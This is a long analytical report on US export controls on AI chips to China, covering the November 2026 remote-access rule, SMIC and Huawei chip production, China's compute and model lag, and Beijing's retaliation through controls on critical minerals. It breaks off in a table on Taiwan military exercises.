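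Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company rented its chips or smuggled them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has not allowed into China. If he is right, the companies could have used the chips abroad, obtained them illegally or done both.

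### The November 2026 rule

Reports differ on when the remote-access rule began because it had three dates. BIS dated its announcement 15 November and released the text the next day. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chips already in transit to a customer could qualify for a separate 30-day allowance.

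Estimates of the threshold also vary, because the number of chips that add up to 12 million units of processing performance depends on the model. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100s or H200s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The earlier figure of 570 was for chips at the January rule's speed ceiling. Data centres that share work over a network are counted together towards the threshold. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, which may spare some of ByteDance's business.

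Companies must also obtain licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach China illegally. Exporters need no licence if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and they report the sale. Officials will review applications for data centres serving Chinese customers case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule therefore puts rented computing at the second step of a staged control, with no embargo yet. It also removed the unenforced framework of January 2025, including its control on model weights.

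The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He was under scrutiny for his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said on X that the controversy had driven the rule. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

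BIS also now says that some of the rentals were illegal all along, because a chip exported to serve a Chinese customer was "for an entity" in China. This conflicts with its earlier advice. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which the House passed in January 2026, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable. Whatever a court decides, Chinese companies that followed the published advice have learned that officials can change their interpretation of existing rules as well as issue new ones.

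### What buyers learn from an irregular sequence

Chinese buyers could reasonably expect to get some older American chips eventually, but not the latest ones. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of expanding controls since October 2022, despite the reversals. Washington kept the newest American chips off the Chinese market throughout, and when it wanted a deal it offered the H200, which Nvidia had already replaced with a better chip.

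The timing of changes was much harder to predict, and buyers could do little to influence it. Washington loosened the controls in return for revenue and trade concessions, and tightened them after a scandal. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, it suspended for one year a new rule extending the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies. None of this depended on how a particular Chinese company used its chips, so good behaviour did not make its supply safer.

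Chips already in a buyer's own data centre in China kept working through every change, while orders, licences and rental contracts were much less secure. Irregular controls therefore encourage companies to take delivery early and to own chips at home when they can. They also make a loosening less likely to persuade companies to rely on American chips. Suppose a company thinks there is an 85 percent chance each year that it will keep its access to these chips. Over the three years it might take to plan and fill a large data centre, the chance of uninterrupted access is only 61 percent. The remaining 39 percent chance of a cutoff is high enough to justify building the domestic plant in the earlier example, which cost 30 percent of the loss from a cutoff.

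Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in order to reduce demand for Chinese chips. This required buyers to believe the supply would last, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China within a year of his announcement.

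## Have the chip controls slowed or sped up China's chips and AI?

American controls have slowed China's production of advanced chips and probably reduced its total computing power, yet its best AI models trail American ones by only about half a year. Chinese models can do well while domestic chips lag because developers train many of these models on foreign chips. The controls have also sped up Chinese work on chipmaking tools, although the most advanced Chinese machine had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it in December 2025.

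### How SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without the best machines

Lithography machines print circuit patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, use 13.5-nanometre light and can print lines about 13 nanometres wide. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Without that pressure, SMIC would have received its first one in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

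"7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips. Their lines are mostly wider than 7 nanometres, but still too fine to print with a single exposure to deep ultraviolet light. A manufacturer can print them by exposing the same layer several times, with each pattern filling gaps left by the one before. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018. SMIC followed with a simple chip for mining cryptocurrency, which analysts identified in July 2022. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made with its 7-nanometre process.

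The phone proved that SMIC could make an advanced chip without EUV, and many people took this to mean that the controls had failed. But SMIC had reached 7 nanometres before the broad American rule of October 2022, so that rule can't have caused the breakthrough. TSMC had also already shown that the method worked. The phone revealed little about cost.

Repeated exposure is expensive because each pass takes machine time and can introduce a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has ten layers that each need one pass with EUV or four with DUV, and that every pass spoils 1 percent of the chips. About 90 percent of the chips would work with EUV and about 67 percent with DUV, and DUV would take four times as many exposures per chip.

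Defects also ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. If a wafer averages one fatal defect per five square centimetres (an assumed figure), about 82 percent of one-square-centimetre phone processors will work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, reports that Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimetres each. At the same defect rate, only 26 percent of those pieces would work. Huawei cut the size to about four square centimetres for its next chip, the Ascend 950, which would raise the share to 45 percent. Epoch AI thinks low yields were the likely reason.

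SMIC does not publish its yields. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says only that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC. An industry official quoted in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* argues that the economics of repeated exposure "simply don't work". That is true for a company that has to make a profit, but Beijing can pay for the wasted chips if it considers the supply important enough.

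### China's own lithography machines

China has reportedly started mass-producing the more advanced "immersion" type of DUV machine, which SMIC uses for its best chips. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report from July 2026, identifies the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 that planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The company's name comes from a single unnamed source, who also said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. They would still give Chinese factories a fallback if the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling or servicing its older models.

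EUV is much harder. Business Standard's *How China's 'Manhattan Project' aims to break Western control of AI chips*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, who reverse-engineered ASML's machines. The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, adds that the team salvaged parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, and that Chinese optics still trailed those of Carl Zeiss, ASML's German supplier.

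Much work remains on the EUV light source. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited one that it says produces more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that an early generation of ASML's machines had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for high-volume production. Langdao expects to take another three to five years to bring its source to market.

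Outside experts give later dates than the insiders, partly because they are dating a different milestone. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist quoted by The Korea Herald, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but a machine for mass production is unlikely within a decade. Both he and the insiders could be right, since ASML took many years to get from a working prototype to a machine factories could rely on.

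The timing suggests that the controls sped up this work. The Shenzhen machine is part of a six-year national programme, which would have begun around the time SMIC lost its first EUV order. A Chinese chipmaker with access to ASML's machines would have had little reason to pay for an inferior copy. But Chinese work on lithography predates the controls. Aishengna took in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which had been trying to build lithography machines since 2002.

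### Foreign tools kept arriving

China's factories also bought far more foreign equipment after the controls began. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), studies monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares products the United States had restricted for China with unrestricted products and destinations, before and after four rounds of controls between 2020 and 2023.

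| Exporter | Change in chipmaking equipment sold to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |
| All exporters studied except the United States | +66% |

The overall increase was about $11.5 billion over the earlier annual average. American equipment exports did not change significantly, so the other countries' sales seem to have added to American ones instead of replacing them. American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent.

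Before the controls, exports of the restricted and unrestricted products had followed similar trends, which makes the comparison more credible. The size of the effect is less certain. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for broader swings in demand, the 66 percent increase shrank to 37 percent. Some Chinese buyers were also stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023. The trade categories also combine different kinds of machine. China got a great many older machines but no EUV machines.

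### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A common measure that combines number and speed is H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total rated speed. By that measure, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

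The tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more than the processors themselves. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by where their memory probably comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
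| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the American rule of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet mass-producing HBM, and that Huawei was shipping its own-brand HBM without saying who made it.

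The 2025 output depended even more on foreign factories. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. AI Frontiers says a shell company obtained more than two million chips from TSMC for Huawei before the scheme ended in 2024. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. He underestimated how many chips Huawei would ship, but the 800,000 figure overstates what Chinese industry produced on its own.

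Huawei's output can grow quickly without bringing it much closer to Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's own factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's output is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, which would still leave Nvidia's output about 100 times larger. Over those two years, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise more than eightfold, from roughly 115,000 H100-equivalents to one million.

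This calculation leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM. If all the chips in the table whose memory is probably Chinese run at half an H100's speed, they add up to about 495,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. But the 950PR is less useful than its rated speed suggests, because its slower memory is better suited to processing a question than to generating the answer.

Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting very many of them, and it plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips this year. Nvidia usually joins 72 in its fastest networks, but it gives each chip guaranteed bandwidth to all the others, which Huawei can't do at that scale. Huawei's other option is to build more factories. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their advanced output from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025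 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Most of that expansion would depend on DUV machines, which China still mainly imports.

### What the companies say

Huawei and Nvidia both benefit when people believe Chinese chips are advancing quickly, because that belief helps Huawei win orders and state support and helps Nvidia argue that Washington should let it sell in China. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and has announced that its next training chip will arrive nine months early. Jensen Huang, while he still ran Nvidia, said its share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Nvidia had stopped official shipments, but smuggled Nvidia chips were still reaching Chinese buyers.

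Market share is a poor measure of progress. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies' share of AI chip sales in China will rise from 45 percent in 2025 to nearly 90 percent in 2026, while their shipments grow by more than 83 percent. For every 100 AI chips sold in China in 2025, about 91 would be sold in 2026, 82 of them Chinese and 9 foreign. The lost foreign chips were mostly faster than the Chinese ones. Beijing caused part of that loss by discouraging companies from buying chips that Washington had approved.

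UDN reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind American ones and that the real problem is making enough of them. He expects the shortage to ease in about five years. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese chips will trail in performance by three to four years until at least 2030. Liang's complaint about supply is more credible than his praise for the technology, because he buys chips but also works closely with Huawei.

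### How much computing power does China have?

Estimates of China's total compute differ by a little more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of around two million. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million, counting chips bought, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad. The Institute for Progress put it at 4.6 million in October, according to the Russian news report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* from ServerNews.

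A second ChinaTalk author worked backwards from how much computing Chinese users seem to need and also got 2.8 million. The match gives the figure less support than it appears to, because the second estimate depends on an assumption that 20 percent of China's AI chips are in use at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's data.

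Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones, so export controls do not explain the whole gap in compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and the main Chinese ones about $102 billion. The Chinese figure is 13 percent of the American one, close to the 14 percent ratio that Epoch AI's compute shares imply. On these figures, China might have had far less compute than the United States even with open trade.

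But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the 3.4 million H200s and similar chips in the American licence applications would have increased the Institute for Progress's count of 4.6 million by almost three-quarters. Even if the applicants asked for twice what they needed, the controls and Beijing's obstruction together kept a large amount of computing power out of China.

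Chinese companies also get less processing speed for their money. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a Huawei 950DT provides about 30 percent as much per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Which chips the controls permit also matters a great deal. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the policy change on chips like the H200 could narrow the gap between Nvidia's restricted and exportable chips from 23.6 times to about 3.5 times.

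### A lag of months

Chinese AI models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. The Institute for Progress puts the models' lag at about 6.5 months. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese government rejects American accusations that Chinese companies do this maliciously.

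These figures allow a rough guess at how much the controls delayed Chinese developers. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds a little over three months before distillation. If the American advantage under open trade had matched the difference in spending, about 7.5 times, the lead would have been about nine and a half months before distillation instead of 13, and about five months after it instead of 6.5. The controls would therefore have delayed Chinese models by a month or two once distillation is counted. This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, but it suggests why a large loss of chips may barely affect model rankings.

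Rankings also depend on the test. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 uses Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Heffernan reports that in March the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Heffernan also gives the gap as 2.7 percent, but that percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. The gap can be wider on harder tasks. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, did significantly worse than the newest American models on cyber tasks.

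The controls may have made it harder to serve users than to train models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run state data centres. If those reports are right, some of the shortage came from giving chips to operators who did not use them well.

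### What the models were trained on

A strong Chinese AI model is evidence that China has successfully replaced foreign chips with its own only if the developer trained the model on Chinese chips. In the best-known cases, the developer did not, or people dispute whether it did.

- **DeepSeek V3.** DeepSeek said it trained the model behind its breakthrough of early 2025 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Allen, a CSIS researcher, told Congress that if DeepSeek had used the better H100, saying so would have meant confessing to a breach of American law.
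- **DeepSeek's R2 project.** The company tried to train this model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.
- **DeepSeek V4.** DeepSeek optimised this model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that its own service runs on them. This is real substitution in running a model, but it does not show which chips trained it.
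- **Kimi K3.** Moonshot's accusers say it trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.
- **Zhipu.** Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* describes one of this company's models as built with Huawei's Ascend chips. If that covers the full training run, it is better evidence of substitution than anything DeepSeek has done.

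Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made a weaker form of the acceleration claim, arguing that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers were trying to get more performance out of limited compute. He listed a shortage of capital among the reasons, so they would have had to economise to some extent even without the controls. When a Chinese company publishes an efficient method, an American rival can also use it, and on many more chips.

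CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that DeepSeek made real technical advances but attributes part of its success to flaws in the early controls. The obvious example is the year of legal H800 sales. DeepSeek's results are therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese company could have done under effective controls.

### Money that was coming anyway

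China backed its 2014 chip plan with a national fund, the "Big Fund", which put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase. The Made in China 2025 plan then set a target for Chinese-made chips to supply 70 percent of the home market by 2025. The fund's second phase, in 2019, was worth about $28 billion, 40 percent more than the first. The third, in 2024, was worth about $47 billion, about two-thirds more than the second. This is consistent with some acceleration after 2022, but funding was already growing before then.

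The same problem affects production figures. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of the world's chip output rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, just after the broadest controls. They think the rise probably came from new factories built under earlier industrial plans. The figure also covers all chips, including older ones used in cars and appliances, which the controls did not target.

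Studies that compare affected firms with unaffected ones provide better evidence, and Bonnet and colleagues review several. Anwar and colleagues found that restricted Chinese firms that had relied on American imports became more innovative, while their American suppliers became less so. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers were more likely to end relationships with restricted customers, and that the Chinese firms rebuilt their supply chains. The American suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs.

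These studies support the acceleration effect for individual firms, with two reservations. First, American officials tended to restrict firms that were already technologically ambitious and might have innovated faster than others anyway. Second, a restricted firm can become more innovative at the expense of other Chinese firms. If Huawei hires 1,000 chip engineers from unrestricted Chinese companies, Huawei will look more innovative by comparison even if China as a whole invents nothing more. Patents are a common measure of innovation, but a firm can patent many ways around a missing machine and still make fewer chips than it would have with the machine.

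The controls probably had their largest effect on customers. Before 2022 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had good reasons to prefer Nvidia, and Huawei struggled to win their orders. All three have now ordered from Huawei, which gives it revenue and customers whose engineers can report faults. Beijing has pushed them hard to switch. According to UDN, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor. Officials had also taken offence when Lutnick said America would sell China only its "fourth best" product. Some of this demand would therefore probably continue even if America loosened the controls.

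### How long the slowdown could last

The best argument that the controls work is China's shortfall in chip volume. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed very rapid growth, with Huawei making four million AI chips in 2027, and still found that the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. AI Frontiers argues that without the controls, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. This is speculative because it assumes that SMIC would have mastered EUV machines after buying them, and Intel and Samsung found that difficult. But access to the machines would hardly have made SMIC do worse.

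The strongest argument that the controls backfire is about the long term. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the controls have "supercharged" China's decades-old quest for self-sufficiency, though it also quotes an expert who thinks they still do China a lot of harm. The argument holds even if China does not catch up this decade. If the Shenzhen project eventually produces a reliable EUV machine, the United States and its allies will lose most of their power to restrict China's chips, and Chinese toolmakers will compete with ASML outside China.

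| Outcome | Effect up to 2026 | Likely effect around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Sped up at home, while China lacked EUV | Still sped up, but mass production with Chinese EUV is unlikely |
| Advanced chips | Slowed substantially | Still slowed, by less if Chinese HBM expands as planned |
| Total compute | Probably slowed, by an unknown amount | Depends mainly on access to foreign chips |
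| AI models | Probably slowed by a few months at most | Uncertain, and larger if progress comes to need much more compute |

Even under a generous forecast, the slowdown in China's chipmaking lasts to the end of the decade. Epoch AI assumes that China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, more than 13 times its total for 2026 but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The forecast relies on both companies' published plans, and Huawei could fall behind its own. The forecast could also be too low if China gets working EUV machines early, but a machine that prints its first chips in 2030 would add little to that year's output.

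## How has China retaliated, and have the controls changed its military conduct?

China has retaliated against American chip controls mainly by restricting minerals that American factories need, and in 2025 these restrictions won it concessions. Its military pressure on Taiwan has also grown, but the large exercises followed political events in Taiwan and the United States more closely than new chip controls. China was also expanding its nuclear forces before the broad controls of October 2022.

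### From licences to a ban

China passed an Export Control Law in 2020 that, according to CSIS, closely follows the American system. Its first controls in the chip dispute covered gallium, used in power and radio chips, and germanium, used in infrared optics. Exporters of both have needed licences since 1 August 2023, according to IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium*. A former vice-minister of commerce, quoted by LexBlog, said at the time that China would escalate its countermeasures if the technology restrictions became tougher. China supplied 99 percent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

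On 2 December 2024, the United States restricted exports of memory and chipmaking tools to China. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (2024) announced that it would "in principle" permit no exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials, such as industrial diamonds, to the United States. It also banned sales of any dual-use item to American military users and threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed the listed Chinese materials on to an American buyer. China had moved from requiring export licences to imposing an embargo in 16 months. Because the ban came only a day after the American rule (Trivium China, *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US*, 2024), officials had probably prepared it while the press was reporting that the rule was coming.

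China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States threatened little direct damage to the American economy as a whole. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a total ban on both metals could cost about $3.4 billion in output, or roughly 0.01 percent of the economy. The ban also won no visible concession from Washington, which restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025.

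Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These are 17 metals, some of which are used to make the strong magnets in electric motors and guided weapons. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that in April 2025 China required export licences for seven of them and for the magnets. China was responding to President Trump's new tariffs, not a chip rule, and the requirement slowed shipments to every country. In mid-May, after BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, China stopped all rare-earth exports, according to CSIS. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

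Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software, aviation equipment and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June the two governments settled. China agreed to issue rare-earth licences, while the United States lifted its new controls, agreed to license the H20 and, in CSIS's reading, at least implied that it would hold back further controls. The implied promise of restraint was new, but the other two US concessions mostly restored the earlier position, because American firms had sold the H20 freely until April and the design-software control was only a few weeks old.

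### A Chinese copy of the American rules

The restraint lasted three months. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. Liu (2025) reports in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* that this could affect tens of thousands of firms.

Ten days later China announced much wider rules on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) describes how closely they resembled American ones. China claimed authority over listed foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, so a $50,000 machine containing $50 worth could need a licence from Beijing. It also adopted a version of the 50 percent ownership rule and would by default refuse licences for foreign military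 users. A ministry spokesman said the measures were partly a response to the American rule on subsidiaries.

The part covering foreign-made goods was due to begin on 1 December, but Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed a truce in which each side suspended its newest rules for a year. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), China also suspended its 2024 ban on selling minerals to the United States. Several older controls stayed in force.

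| Chinese control | Introduced | Suspended | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | Never | In force |
| Ban on dual-use sales to the American military | December 2024 | Never | In force |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | November 2025 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
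| Licences for seven rare earths and magnets | April 2025 | Never | In force |
| Wider rules on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | October 2025 | November 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Chinese officials can use the remaining licence requirements to slow exports without refusing them. In May, Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) put China's rare-earth exports at about half their level before the restrictions. That November, American officials were still complaining that magnet shipments were late and small.

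### November 2026

The suspension of the October 2025 rules was due to expire first. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China extended it by two months on 9 November. The extension came a week before the United States published its rule on rented computing, so it is not evidence of how Beijing would respond to that rule.

The suspension of the mineral ban was a better test, because Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse on 27 November, eleven days after the chip rule came out. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that the ministry extended the suspension by two months a week later.

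China had several reasons to wait. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology controls while Chinese minerals kept flowing. The chip rule strained that bargain, but abandoning the bargain would also have ended the tariff truce. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and was due to see him again in Miami in December. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought officials in Beijing blamed the rule on divisions within the American government, and so wanted to protect their relationship with the president. Extending the suspension of its mineral export ban only briefly also let China keep the ban as a threat. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its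 ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that the extension would run out at about the same time as the tariff truce, on 10 January.

On 30 November China announced that exports of certain legged robots and their parts would require licences. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats this as retaliation for American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The official reason, reported in Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that such robots can do reconnaissance and dispose of explosives. In August China had also retaliated against actions by the American telecoms regulator by tightening controls on drones and listing six American organisations. Chinese officials called that response "overall restrained" in China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

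Beijing may therefore be matching American measures product by product while saving mineral restrictions for a larger dispute. On 1 December the ministry was still criticising the chip rule, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Two weeks is too short a period to conclude that it had decided against retaliation.

### The United States as a target

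The United States responded to mineral controls in much the same ways as China responded to chip controls.

| Response | China, facing chip controls | The United States, facing mineral controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Chips, memory and chipmaking tools | A government-backed mineral reserve of about $12 billion |
| Evasion | Smuggling and shell companies | Antimony bought through Thailand and Mexico |
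| Substitution | Huawei's chips and a prototype EUV machine | Mines, refineries and magnet plants |
| Retaliation | Mineral controls | Controls on design software, ethane and aviation equipment |
| Concession | Resumed rare-earth licences | Lifted new controls and suspended the rule on subsidiaries |

American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the months after China's December 2024 ban, although neither country mines much antimony. China's threat against third-country sellers evidently did not stop this trade, just as American rules have not stopped chips from reaching China through South-East Asia.

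The American effort to produce its own minerals also began before the Chinese restrictions usually credited with prompting it. On 20 March 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits, two weeks before China required licences for rare-earth exports but after it banned exports of gallium and germanium. Tech Times reports that similar efforts in 2020 and 2022 achieved little, partly because mines and refineries take years to build.

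The US response after April 2025 was more forceful. That July the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and promised to buy the output of a magnet plant planned for 2028. The minimum price protects the company if China loosens its controls and wins back customers. Beijing's support protects Chinese chipmakers in much the same way.

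In November 2026, Trump said the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That timeline is hard to reconcile with a magnet plant due in 2028. In the same week, he promoted mineral deals with India, Australia and Japan, which The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* described as an attempt to reduce dependence on China.

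The two targets differed most in how quickly they conceded. Washington eased its controls within weeks of the rare-earth stoppage, whereas years of chip controls have not led Beijing to abandon its chip programme. The difference probably reflects what each sender wanted more than how resolved each target was. China wanted particular rules removed, which American officials could do quickly, whereas the United States wanted China to stay behind technologically. American carmakers also had small stocks of magnets and nothing to replace them with, while Chinese AI companies could use older chips or rent new ones abroad.

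### Exercises, warheads and budgets

China's main exercises around Taiwan do not follow the timing of new export controls. If losing access to chips had made China more willing to use force, we might expect its military activity to rise soon after each one.

| Activity near Taiwan | Political event just before | Position of the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Visit by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House | Two months before the broad chip rule |
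| April 2023 | Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor in California | Six months after the broad rule |
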